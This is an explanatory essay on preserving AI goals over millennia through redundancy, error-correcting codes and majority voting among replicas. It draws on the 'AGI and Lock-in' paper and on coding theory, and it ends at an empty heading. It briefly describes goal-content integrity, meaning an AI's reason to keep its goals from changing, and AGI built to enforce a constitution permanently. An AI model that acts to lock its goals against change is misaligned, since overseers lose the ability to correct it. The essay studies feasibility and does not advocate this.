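# Redundancy, error correction and consensus among copies as means of preserving AI goals over millennia

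## The claim that AI goals could be kept exactly for millennia

A present-day AI system that writes text or computer code consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. Together they determine how the system behaves. An operator can copy the weights to another machine with every bit the same, which nobody can do with a brain.

Several writers on the long-term future argue that, with enough redundancy and error correction, an AI system's goal could last unchanged for thousands, millions, or even billions of years. They reason that if the weights and the program fix what the system pursues, keeping them intact keeps the goal intact. Engineers already know a good deal about keeping data intact. They store spare copies, add *error-correcting codes* (extra bits, computed from the data, that let a machine find and repair a limited number of errors), and have several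 machines do the same work and take the majority's answer.

Here, a *copy* is a stored duplicate of the data, and a *replica* is a running duplicate of the system. A photocopied recipe is a copy, and a second cook who makes soup from it is a replica. Copies guard against loss, while replicas can also expose mistakes in the work itself. If two cooks get different soups from the same recipe, at least one of them has made a mistake.

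### The argument in *AGI and Lock-in*

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest version of the claim in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that, given AGI, people could preserve detailed specifications of many different goals without losing any information, and could build institutions that would pursue those goals for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. They use *lock-in* to mean the moment after which much less uncertainty remains about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run.

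Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, divides the part about preservation into three components: storing complex values digitally, correcting errors to keep them accurate, and storing them in many places so they survive large accidents.

Storing a goal is difficult because goals are hard to write down. A written law or creed covers the cases its drafters foresaw, and later readers disagree about the rest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose storing a whole mind, either a newly designed AI system or a whole-brain emulation, which is a simulation of one person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would. When an unforeseen case comes up, an institution starts the stored mind afresh, describes the case and asks for a ruling. Their examples of goals that could be kept this way include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular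 religion, and always doing what some particular group of people would have wanted. The last example best shows the limits of a text, because no document of reasonable length could list what a group of people would have wanted in every case. The institution could instead ask emulations of those people.

Error correction deals with small faults, such as a *bit flip*, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it would make errors extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years. Finnveden estimates that keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years would take five petabytes of storage.

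Large faults need a different remedy, because an earthquake or a dropped computer can destroy the data and its error-correcting code together. The remedy is to keep copies in many distant places and replace any that are damaged or lost. All the copies would be lost only if a catastrophe struck every site before anyone could make a replacement, or if somebody destroyed them on purpose. The three authors add that large faults tend to be noticeable, because either somebody sees the accident or the system promptly malfunctions. A hidden change that matters only on rare occasions would be unusual. That is an empirical claim about machines, and it has exceptions, which engineers call *silent data corruption*, meaning a wrong value that no check reports.

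On global disasters, *AGI and Lock-in* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk this century of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery. If that rate held in every century, the chance of getting through a million years would be about 37%. The paper's case therefore also depends on a civilisation run by AI being much hardier than ours. It argues that asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, and that machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could keep running until the dust settled.

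### Why a digital copy differs from a human heir

People have always tried to pass on their values, but the values have usually changed in the process. Formation Research gives the example of North Korea, where the regime has tried to keep its ideology constant, yet each new leader has differed in personality, health and competence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimates that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most rulers lose power for reasons that exact copying would not prevent.

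The technical difference between the two kinds of inheritance is what happens to small errors. Suppose a value is recorded as a level between 0 and 1 on a continuous medium, such as magnetic tape, and each copying adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of copyings. It is 0.5 after 25 generations and 1.0 after 100, which is as large as the whole range, so the recording is then worthless even though each copying added only a small error.

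If a machine allows only the levels 0 and 1 and rounds to the nearer one each time it reads, an error of 0.1 disappears at the next reading. Only an error above 0.5 does harm. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, that happens about three times in ten million copyings, and the chance that the value is wrong after 100 generations is around 3 in 100,000. Halving the noise reduces the chance per copying to less than one in 10^23. This large gain in fidelity from a modest improvement in the medium is the main reason people talk about preserving goals for millions of years.

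Even with rounding, a bit can flip, and the machine will then keep copying the wrong bit unless it has something to compare it with. Discrete symbols therefore need redundancy as well. DNA is also a string of discrete symbols, yet cells let through occasional copying mistakes, which natural selection works on.

Humans have long had a discrete medium of their own in writing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), attribute the survival of some religions and political institutions over centuries partly to people's ability to store and copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. They expect a regime to secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows a limit of exact copying, since Americans can still read every word of the Constitution of 1787 and have argued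 ever since about what the words require.

### What the authors assume, and what they leave open

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such stability is feasible, but not that it is likely, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would want it. They think locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but that some things, such as basic human rights, might be worth making permanent.

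They are more sure of some parts than others. The preservation of information and the defence of a dominant institution against outside disruption seem "solid" to them. They are less certain that the AI systems could be given the intended goals and would then stay faithful, and they concede that they have no arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society that accepted complete stagnation could manage it. Alien civilisations aside, they think a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, and that it deserves at least 20% probability.

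The argument about preservation depends mostly on two technical assumptions. The first is that the thing to be kept is a finite string of bits. This holds for an AI system that already runs on digital hardware. It holds for a human being only after somebody has scanned the brain, and error correction cannot restore what the scan missed. Likewise, if developers meant to give a system one goal and training produced another, exact copying will preserve the unintended goal just as well.

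The other assumption is that errors are mostly *independent*, so that one failure does not make another more likely. Take two battery alarm clocks, each of which fails one morning in a thousand. If they fail independently, both let their owner down on the same morning only once in a million, and a third clock brings it to once in a billion. This multiplication is what makes a handful of copies so powerful. A *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes several copies or replicas fail together, spoils it. Plug all the clocks into the mains, and let a power cut strike one night in 10,000. The risk of oversleeping can then never fall below one in 10,000, whether the owner has three clocks or three hundred. Formally, if a common cause strikes with probability *c* and each of *n* copies otherwise fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of losing all of them is

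*c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*

Adding copies shrinks only the term containing *pⁿ*. Placing the copies far apart is meant to lower *c*, and it works against earthquakes, but it would do much less against a fault in software that every site runs.

The claim also concerns a maintained system. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind an institution that replaces lost copies, has power to run its machines and can defend them. In their central case, it has no serious military or economic rival. The claim does not cover a hard drive sealed in a vault for a million years, which would face different problems.

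### Earlier and later statements

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *goal-content integrity* to the idea that almost any agent with a final goal has a reason to stop that goal from changing, because its future self will promote the goal only if it still has it. An AI system might therefore help preserve its own goals. Riedel (2021) later addressed whether it could succeed, arguing in *Value lock-in notes* that if stable, goal-oriented AGI exists, it will be technologically feasible for such an agent to fix its goals and values permanently. This argument assumes stability, so it gives no reason to accept its conclusion to someone who doubts that an AGI's goals would be stable.

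The newest of these statements is *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, gives it the means to do so, and stores its weights in several locations. From time to time it reloads the original AGI to check that the systems now enforcing the constitution, which have learned and changed in the meantime, still hold to the goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. He also thinks that digital minds could keep their exact values and ways of making decisions for potentially millions of years.

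MacAskill adds that a government that can secure itself for ten years may use that time to find a way to last another twenty, and use those twenty to find a way to last forty. If so, its initial engineering only has to work until the next improvement, not for a million years.

For the technical case, MacAskill and Formation Research both refer readers to *AGI and Lock-in*. Formation Research remarks that nobody has worked explicitly on the error-correction properties of digital minds since that document introduced the topic. Their agreement with it is therefore not independent confirmation, and the engineering argument has to rest on what is known about codes, voting and real machines.

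### Three things that would have to stay the same

"Keeping a goal" can mean preserving the stored bits, keeping the program running correctly, or preserving the system's understanding of its goal. People easily confuse these meanings.

The stored bits are the weights and the program in memory or on disk. Preserving them means being able to read back the original string exactly, after any length of time.

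A processor can make mistakes even when every stored bit is right. A chip that occasionally multiplies two numbers wrongly makes a system behave as if its weights were different. The remedy is again redundancy, with several replicas doing the same calculation and the system using the majority's answer.

Both of these are engineering questions, because one can state exactly what counts as an error, measure how often errors occur, and ask how much redundancy brings the rate down to a given level. How the system interprets its goal may not be an engineering question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data", and a system that acts in the world has to process a great deal of new data.

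Suppose an AI is stored with the task of preserving democracy, and a few centuries later people can duplicate themselves. The AI must decide whether someone with a thousand duplicates gets a thousand votes. To do that it has to learn what duplication is, and in learning this it may come to understand "person" or "vote" differently. Even if every bit in the archive were intact and every calculation correct, its ruling might be one that the founders would have called a betrayal, or one they would have made themselves had they known the facts. Comparing the stored file with the original would not show which.

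How exactly an AI system's goal could be preserved depends heavily on how the system stores it. If designers could put the goal in a component separate from everything the system learns, preserving it would be much like preserving a file, though the concepts used to state the goal could still shift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe human values as spread over many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and they allow that AGI's values might be too. In that case, learning could alter the goal without any malfunction. They propose to contain this kind of *goal drift* with resets, supervision and repeated testing.

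## What coding theory proves about storing data without error

A goal stored in an AI system's weights lasts only as long as the weights do, however the system interprets it. Since the 1940s, mathematicians have studied how much spare storage it takes to keep a string of bits intact, and how long it can be kept that way. Their results are precise, but most assume that errors occur independently.

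### Voting and scrubbing

Suppose we store one bit in *N* places, where *N* is odd so that a vote cannot tie. At regular intervals a machine reads all *N* copies, finds the majority value, and writes it back to every copy. Engineers call this *scrubbing*. Assume that between two scrubs each copy flips with a small probability *q*, independently of the others. The vote corrects the flipped copies if they are a minority, and gives the wrong value only if at least *k* = (*N* + 1)/2 copies flip in the same interval.

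There are C(*N*, *k*) ways to pick which *k* copies flip (the binomial coefficient, "*N* choose *k*"), and any particular set of *k* flips together with probability *q*ᵏ. The chance that the vote goes wrong in one interval is therefore about

C(*N*, *k*) × *q*ᵏ

The formula ignores cases in which more than *k* copies flip, which are far rarer when *q* is small. It gives 3*q*² for three copies and 10*q*³ for five. Each further pair of copies multiplies the failure rate by a little less than 4*q*. If a copy flips once in a million intervals, every added pair makes failures at least 250,000 times rarer.

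Scrubbing more often also helps, and it needs no extra storage. If a copy flips at a rate of *λ* per day and the machine scrubs every *τ* days, then *q* = *λτ*, and the failure rate per day is C(*N*, *k*) × *λ*ᵏ × *τ*ᵏ⁻¹. Scrubbing hourly instead of daily cuts failures 24-fold with three copies and 576-fold with five. But Finnveden, who assumed daily scrubbing in his own estimate, says that very frequent resets might interfere with the computer's normal work and might eventually introduce more errors than they repair.

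### A petabyte for a billion years

He uses this formula to estimate that five petabytes of storage would keep one petabyte intact for a billion years. He takes a flip rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day from an answer on a programmers' forum. That rate is for working memory (RAM), which he expects to be less stable than disk storage, and the rates that spacecraft and data centres have recorded are a better guide. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days and a petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the file has about 2.9 × 10²⁷ chances of an error, one for each bit on each day.

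| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that defeat the vote | Chance per bit per day | Wrong bits expected after a billion years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about half the file |
| 3 | 2 | 6.8 × 10⁻²² | about 2 million |
| 5 | 3 | 3.4 × 10⁻³² | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

An unprotected bit flips about 5.5 times on average over the billion years, so the chance that it never flips is *e*⁻⁵·⁵, or 0.4%. By then its value is about as likely to be wrong as right. With three copies, the probability that a particular bit goes wrong is about 2.5 in ten billion, which still leaves about two million wrong bits in a petabyte on average. With five copies, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error.

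The estimate depends on the cube of the flip rate, so an error in the forum's figure matters a lot. If bits flip ten times as often, the chance of at least one wrong bit rises from 0.01% to about 10%, and if they flip a hundred times as often, the expected number of wrong bits is about a hundred. But even at that hundredfold rate, going from five copies to seven, which takes only two more petabytes of storage, brings the expected number below one millionth.

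Voting among copies in one building does not protect the data from a fire, so Finnveden stores five copies at each of five sites, which takes 25 times the original storage. He assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, or about one loss every three years, which he thinks is too pessimistic for a careful operator. If the operator notices each loss at once and replaces the data within a day, the probability of losing all five sites together is 10⁻¹⁵ per day, and the data has about a 99.96% chance of surviving the billion years.

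Voting among the five sites, with one copy each, would not quite be enough. On about five days in every thousand, one site is missing, and the other four can split two against two. At Finnveden's flip rate, such ties would affect about 20,000 bits of the petabyte over the billion years, so each site needs some way to detect its own errors.

A reader of the estimate asked Finnveden whether a civilisation that spent 24/25 of its storage on redundancy would lose out to rivals that did not. He agreed that this would be a serious handicap if every bit it produced needed protection, but thought that protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little storage. A network with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so 25 copies would fit on a handful of hard drives. He also suggested that rivals would gain little by neglecting errors,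 because random errors might split an institution into quarrelling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer.

The reader then asked why a ruler without rivals would not accept a small risk of drift in exchange for, say, ten times the usable storage. Finnveden answered that such a ruler would have enormous resources anyway, so if its wants were limited, it could satisfy them and still protect against drift. If its wants were unlimited, it would care mostly about the resources of the wider universe, which it could only use later, and would therefore be even more averse to drift. He conceded an exception for values that discount the future simply because it is the future. This is a reasonable answer, but the reader's 96% also assumes the most wasteful code.

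### Codes that cost less than copying

Repetition uses its extra bits inefficiently, because each one protects only one bit of data. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a better method in 1950. In his method, each check bit covers several data bits, and the checks overlap so that the pattern of failed checks shows where the error is.

The smallest useful version protects four data bits with three check bits. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7, put the check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4, and put the data at 3, 5, 6 and 7. Choose each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s:

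- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The data bits 1011 go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, in that order. Check 1 covers two 1s in the data, so it is 0. Check 2 covers three, so it is 1. Check 4 covers two, so it is 0. The stored word is 0110011.

If position 6 flips, the stored bits become 0110001. Check 1 still covers an even number of 1s, but checks 2 and 4 now cover an odd number. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flipped bit, and the machine flips it back. This works because every position belongs to a different combination of checks. It also works when a check bit flips, since then only that check fails.

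Three check bits for four data bits add 75% to storage, whereas keeping three copies adds 200%. The advantage grows with the length of the word, because each additional check bit roughly doubles the number of positions that the checks can distinguish. Seven check bits are enough for a 64-bit word. An eighth, which covers the whole word, lets the machine detect that two bits have flipped, but not which two. Without the eighth bit, the machine would respond to a double flip by changing the wrong bit. In the small example, flips at positions 6 and 7 make only check 1 fail, so the machine would flip position 1 and leave three errors instead of two.

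This code uses 12.5% extra storage. At Finnveden's flip rate with daily scrubbing, a petabyte would have two flips in the same word about once every 40 years. The machine would detect the error and fetch that word from another site. The main danger is three flips in the same word on the same day, which the machine may mistake for a single flip and repair wrongly without reporting an error. The chance of even one such triple flip in a billion years is about 1%.

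Reed–Solomon codes, which Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon introduced in 1960, can repair many errors at once. To store the numbers 3 and 2, for example, one can take the straight line *y* = 3 + 2*x* and record its heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 5, 7, 9 and 11. If the 9 later turns into a 4, the other three points still lie on the original line, and no other line passes through more than two of the four points. A reader can therefore recover the line and the two stored numbers.

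The common (255, 223) version does the same with a curve in place of a line. It treats 223 bytes of data as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's value at 255 places, using a special arithmetic on 256 values so that every result fits in one byte. Two different polynomials with 223 coefficients can agree at no more than 222 places, so any two valid blocks differ in at least 33 bytes. If up to 16 bytes go wrong, the damaged block differs from the original in at most 16 places and from every other valid block in at least 17, so the machine can always restore the original by finding the nearest valid block. The 32 extra bytes increase storage by 14%. A byte counts as one error whether one of its bits flips or all eight do, so the code copes well with damage to neighbouring bits.

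At Finnveden's flip rate, the chance that any block in a petabyte scrubbed daily collects 17 wrong bytes in one day at some point in a billion years is about 10⁻¹¹⁸. If the machine scrubbed only once a century, the chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁵. These figures are not forecasts of data loss, since correlated failures would be much more likely, but they show that independent flips are a solved problem with 14% extra storage, whereas repetition needed 400%.

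The same mathematics saves storage between sites. A machine that knows which bytes are missing can rebuild a block from any 223 of its 255 bytes. Similarly, an operator can cut a file into five parts, compute ten pieces from them, and store one piece at each of ten sites, so that any five pieces restore the file. At a 0.1% daily loss per site, the probability that six or more pieces vanish on the same day is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, about a fifth of the risk with five full copies. The ten pieces take two petabytes. A Reed–Solomon code inside each site brings the total to about 2.3 petabytes, compared with 25 in Finnveden's scheme, and the redundant share falls from 96% to a little over half. The drawbacks are that the operator needs ten sites and that no site can restore the file alone.

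### Shannon's limit

How far can such savings go? In 1948 Claude Shannon, also at Bell Labs, found the exact limit for sending messages over a noisy line, and the result carries over to storage, which amounts to sending a message to one's future self. If each bit flips independently with probability *p*, the line has a *capacity* of

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of data per bit sent. Shannon proved that at any rate below the capacity there are codes with an error probability as small as one likes, provided that the blocks are long enough. Above the capacity there are none.

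Shannon showed that longer blocks can make storage as reliable as desired without increasing the proportion of redundancy. With repetition, greater reliability requires more copies. If one bit in a hundred flips between scrubs, it takes 19 copies to bring the chance of a wrong majority vote below 10⁻¹⁵. The capacity at that flip rate is 0.92, so good enough codes can meet the same target with about 9% extra storage. With longer blocks, the same 9% is enough for a target a billion times stricter.

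This bears on the same reader's objection to Finnveden that, for any fixed multiple of storage, an error becomes likely over a long enough period. That is true for a file of fixed size. But with a good code below capacity, the chance of failure in one interval falls exponentially with the block length, and the chance of failure over many intervals is at most the chance for one interval multiplied by the number of intervals. Doubling the block length therefore roughly squares the time that the data can be expected to last, while the storage per bit of data stays the same.

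The theorem assumes that the symbols are discrete, that the decoder works without error, and that flips are independent or nearly so. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) states this last condition in terms of the channel's memory. If each bit depends only on the *m* bits before it, then about *m* extra bits cover the dependence, a small addition to a long message. Shannon's proof shows that good codes exist but doesn't give a way to build them. That was a serious gap for decades, but today's best codes come close to the limit.

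Scrubbing matters even with an ideal code. Suppose we write the petabyte once and read it only after a billion years. At Finnveden's flip rate, almost exactly half the bits will have changed, and the capacity will have dropped to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per stored bit. Recovering the data would take more than four billion times the storage, whereas regular scrubbing would require only 14% extra.

### When the repair machinery is faulty too

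Shannon assumed a perfect decoder, but any real repair circuit consists of parts that fail like the parts it repairs. In *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), Taylor proved that one can build a reliable memory entirely from unreliable components, using a bounded number of components per stored bit. A large enough memory of this type can keep the chance of failure below any chosen limit for any chosen length of time.

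The checks used to correct errors can themselves fail, because a check over many bits adds them one after another and each addition may go wrong. If an adder gives a wrong result once in a thousand uses, a check over 1,000 bits is wrong about 43% of the time, which makes it almost worthless. A check over 15 bits is wrong only 1.4% of the time. Strong codes need long blocks, and many also need long checks.

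Taylor used *low-density parity-check codes*, in which every check covers the same small number of bits however long the block is. His memory keeps several estimates of each bit. In every cycle, the repair circuit recomputes each estimate from all but one of the checks on that bit, and flips it if at least half of them fail. Leaving one check out keeps an error from soon reinforcing itself. As long as the parts are reliable enough, each cycle removes old errors faster than the faulty circuits add new ones, and the share of wrong bits settles at a low level that a decoder can correct.

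Taylor's proof guarantees much less than Shannon's formula suggests. In one of his examples, each part fails about once in a billion uses, every check covers 15 bits and every bit belongs to 14 checks. Doubling the size of the memory then reduces his bound on the failure probability by a factor of about 47. The bound therefore falls as a power of the memory's size, which is far slower than the exponential improvement an error-free decoder offers. The construction also uses more than 38,000 components for every stored bit, which is impractical, but Taylor's aim was to show that a finite number was enough.

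He also considered parts that fail permanently. If nobody replaces them, no fixed amount of redundancy is enough, because eventually too many parts will have failed. With regular replacement, the same proof still holds.

Kuznetsov later refined Taylor's results. According to *Reliable Memories Built from Unreliable Components Based on Expander Graphs* (2007), both men's bounds apply to random codes of unlimited length and assume that the bits stay independent of one another during correction. Finding the least redundancy such a memory needs is harder than showing that a finite amount is enough. *Performance of LDPC Codes Under Faulty Iterative Decoding* (2008) still listed it as a long-standing open problem forty years after Taylor's paper.

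### How many copies it takes to last forever

With a fixed number of copies and a fixed chance of losing each, the data is certain to disappear eventually. If each site loses its copy with probability *μ* per day and the operator keeps *N* copies, all *N* are lost on a given day with probability *μ*ᴺ. The data survives *T* days with probability (1 − *μ*ᴺ)ᵀ, which approaches zero as *T* grows. Finnveden's five sites would reach a 50% chance of total loss after about two trillion years.

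*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that the chance of surviving forever can stay above zero even if the number of copies grows only as fast as the logarithm of time.

The proof is short. Let *N* grow with time as log*ₐ* *t*, the logarithm of the day number *t* to some base *a*. The chance of losing everything on day *t* is then

*μ*ᴺ = *t*⁻ᵇ, where *b* = log*ₐ*(1/*μ*)

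If *a* is smaller than 1/*μ*, then *b* is greater than 1, and the sum of *t*⁻ᵇ over all days is finite. The terms after some day must therefore add up to less than one half. The chance of a total loss after that day is at most their sum, so the data survives from then on with a probability above one half. Only finitely many days come before it, each with a positive chance of survival, so the product of all these chances is positive, and so is the chance of surviving forever. Since log 1 = 0, the operator has to start with at least one copy. Rounding *N* to a whole number doesn't affect the argument.

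For a daily loss of 0.1%, 1/*μ* is 1,000, so base 10 is well below the limit and *b* is 3. After a billion years the schedule requires log₁₀(3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 11.6, or 12 copies. An operator who began with one copy and followed the schedule, rounding up, would run a total risk of about 1%, almost all of it in the first ten days. An operator who began with five copies, added a sixth after 274 years, a seventh after 2,740, and so on, would run a total risk of about one in ten billion over all future time. At base 1,000 the method fails, because the daily risks shrink only as 1/*t* and their sum grows without limit.

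Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for how fast the operator has to make new copies contains an error that does not affect the theorem. They define *μ* as the share of copies that disappears in each period, but then multiply the existing copies by *μ* instead of 1 − *μ* to find how many remain. With the correction, each surviving copy has to become 1/(1 − *μ*) copies per period in the long run, not 1/*μ*. At a daily loss of 0.1%, this factor is about 1.001, so the operator has to make one new copy a day for every thousand in existence, instead of multiplying the copies a thousandfold every day.

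Suppose the chance of losing a copy declines over time in proportion to *t*⁻ᵅ, with *α* less than 1. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that the number of copies still has to grow logarithmically, though more slowly. This follows if the operator lets the time between repairs lengthen as the risk falls. With daily repairs, a fixed number of copies *N* is enough if *N* is greater than 1/*α*, because the daily chance of losing all of them then falls faster than 1/*t*. If *α* is one half, for example, three copies are enough.

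Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, had earlier analysed a simpler plan, in which the operator adds one copy every year and rebuilds any that fail. Even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data has a 0.289 probability of lasting forever. Most of the risk again falls in the early years, and data that survives the first four has about a 94% chance of lasting forever. But this plan requires a billion copies after a billion years, while a logarithmic schedule to base 1.5 would need only about 52 at the same failure rate. Base 10 would fail here, since a 50% failure rate requires a base below 2.

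Eubanks points out that copying helps preserve something only if a surviving copy counts as the thing itself surviving, so it doesn't help with an original oil painting. It does help with a file of weights, because any copy is as good as the first.

Sandberg and Armstrong note that the number of copies could grow much faster than this, up to the cube of time, because the speed of light confines a civilisation to a growing sphere. That growth could last until the expansion of the universe puts further matter out of reach. They worry more about the systems that detect and replace lost copies, which can themselves fail. They suggest keeping several independent systems, increasing their number logarithmically too, and having a higher-level system replace those that break.

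Common-mode failures limit both plans. Eubanks's example is a giant comet. If a comet has any fixed yearly chance *ε* of destroying everything, the chance of surviving *n* years is at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

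## What is proved about computing and agreeing with faulty machines

Taylor's memory keeps data intact even though its own repair circuits fail. An AI system also has to calculate with its weights, and a wrong result at one step becomes an input to the next. If several replicas do the calculation, they have to agree on one answer, which is harder than counting votes.

### When the voter can fail

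In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from parts that make mistakes. He assumed that each part gives the wrong output with a fixed probability *e* every time it operates, independently of the others. Without correction, a bit that passes through enough of these parts becomes about as likely to be wrong as right, like the bits in Finnveden's unprotected petabyte.

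The obvious cure is to run three copies of a machine and pass their outputs through a *majority gate*, a component that outputs whichever value at least two of its three inputs have. But the gate is also a component, and it errs with probability *e* too. Suppose each input is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The gate's output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate errs. Adding the two cases gives the new error probability:

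*p*′ = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

Three such outputs can then feed another majority gate, and so on. If *e* is 1% and the inputs start out wrong 10% of the time, the error falls to 3.7% after one round, 1.4% after two and 1.06% after three, then settles at about 1.03%. It cannot fall below 1%, because the last gate errs that often whatever its inputs are.

If *e* is 20%, the same procedure destroys information. Inputs that are wrong only 1% of the time give outputs that are wrong 20%, 26% and then 30% of the time, and the error climbs towards 50%. To find where the behaviour changes, set *p*′ equal to *p*. One solution is always ½, and the others are

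½ × (1 ± √((1 − 6*e*)/(1 − 2*e*)))

If *e* is below 1/6, the error settles near *e* + 3*e*². Above 1/6, the information is eventually lost however many rounds of voting the machine performs.

The 1/6 limit is optimistic, because it assumes that a gate's three inputs ought to be equal. In a real calculation most gates combine different values, so an error in any one input can make the result wrong. Von Neumann therefore put voting gates after every working gate and triplicated everything that came before. He proved that this keeps errors under control if *e* is below 0.73%. With *e* at 0.41%, the error settles at 2%. But each further step in the chain triples the number of parts. A chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

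### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second construction removes both the explosion in size and the floor at *e*. It carries every signal on a bundle of *N* wires instead of one, so no single last part decides the output. The signal counts as yes if at least 93% of the wires are on, as no if at most 7% are on, and as a malfunction otherwise.

The machine performs each logical operation *N* times in parallel, once for each set of corresponding wires. This increases the share of wrong wires, since a mistake in either input bundle can reach the output. Another layer of gates, the *restoring organ*, then reduces that share by combining wires within the bundle, so that an output wire is usually wrong only if several of the wires feeding it were wrong. The connections must be random, or nearly so, because otherwise the same mistakes can return to the same gates and be repeated.

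The method works if *e* is below 1.07%. Von Neumann calculated how often an operation on whole bundles would fail if single parts failed once in 200 operations:

| Wires in a bundle | Chance that an operation fails |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ |

He applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. To average eight hours between errors, the computer would need bundles of 14,000 wires. The same table implies that doubling the hardware, with bundles of about 28,000 wires, would raise the average to a billion years, about a trillion times longer.

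Still, each part of the original machine becomes 3*N* parts, which von Neumann considered impractical with the technology of 1952. The number was so large mainly because he assumed such unreliable components.

He surmised that *N* would have to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *AGI and Lock-in*, citing von Neumann and a 1990 paper by Nicholas Pippenger, gives the general rule that a reliable version of a calculation with *w* operations needs about *w* log *w* operations. The logarithm arises because each extra replica divides the chance of failure by a roughly constant factor. If a calculation is a thousand times longer, the chance of failure per step has to be a thousand times smaller, and a fixed number of extra replicas achieves that.

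Few replicas are needed when the hardware is good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a scheme in which a machine breaks a calculation into parts, runs each part on several processors, and uses the most common output as the input to the next part. Suppose a processor gets one part in 10¹² wrong and the calculation has 10²⁴ parts. A single processor would make about a trillion errors. With three processors, a wrong result would win the vote on about three parts, and with five the expected number is 10⁻¹¹.

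Each processor can count the votes itself. If it miscounts, it starts the next part from a wrong value, but the others outvote it at the end of that part. Errors in voting are then no worse than other errors in the processor.

This protection ends where the outputs leave the group. If a single wire carries the final decision to a single motor, the resulting action is only as reliable as that wire and motor. An institution that wanted its AI to control something dangerous would need several devices, each driven by a different replica, arranged so that a minority of them could not trigger the action.

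### Computing on encoded data

Codes protect stored data with far less redundancy than copies do. Spielman shows in *Highly Fault-tolerant Parallel Computation* (1996) that computation can also be protected with less redundancy in many cases, so that a machine made of many processors survives any *k* failures without replicating every processor 2*k* + 1 times.

*Reliable Computations Based on Locally Decodable Codes* (Romashchenko, 2005) describes Spielman's model, in which the input and output are words in an error-correcting code. The machine succeeds if its output decodes to the right answer, and it never has to decode the data on a single processor that might fail during the computation.

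For a calculation that takes *t* steps on *w* processors, Spielman proves that the chance of failure is at most *t* × exp(−*w*^¼), with the number of processors multiplied only by a power of the logarithm of *w*. The bound falls as *w* grows. With a million processors running at three billion steps a second, it reaches 1 after about five hours and no longer guarantees anything. With 100 million at the same speed, it stays below 10⁻¹⁷ for a billion years.

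Calculating on encoded data can weaken the code. The Reed–Solomon code in the earlier example stores two numbers as the heights of a straight line at four places. If a machine adds the heights of two such lines, place by place, it gets the heights of another straight line, and the code can still repair one error. If it multiplies them, it gets the heights of a parabola. Three points fix a parabola, so four points can reveal an error but not locate it. The machine has to turn the result back into a straight line before it multiplies again, and it has to do so with faulty parts. A neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions, so the machine would have to do this constantly. Rachlin and Savage, in *A Framework for Coded Computation*, note that computing on encoded data has proved harder than transmitting it, and they prove a minimum overhead for each step.

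Reliable computing also requires massive parallelism, because information decays wherever a computer stores it, even briefly (Gács 1986). If one processor refreshes a memory bit by bit, each bit waits longer as the memory grows and errors accumulate in the meantime, so a large memory needs repair circuits throughout.

### Why a majority vote is not enough

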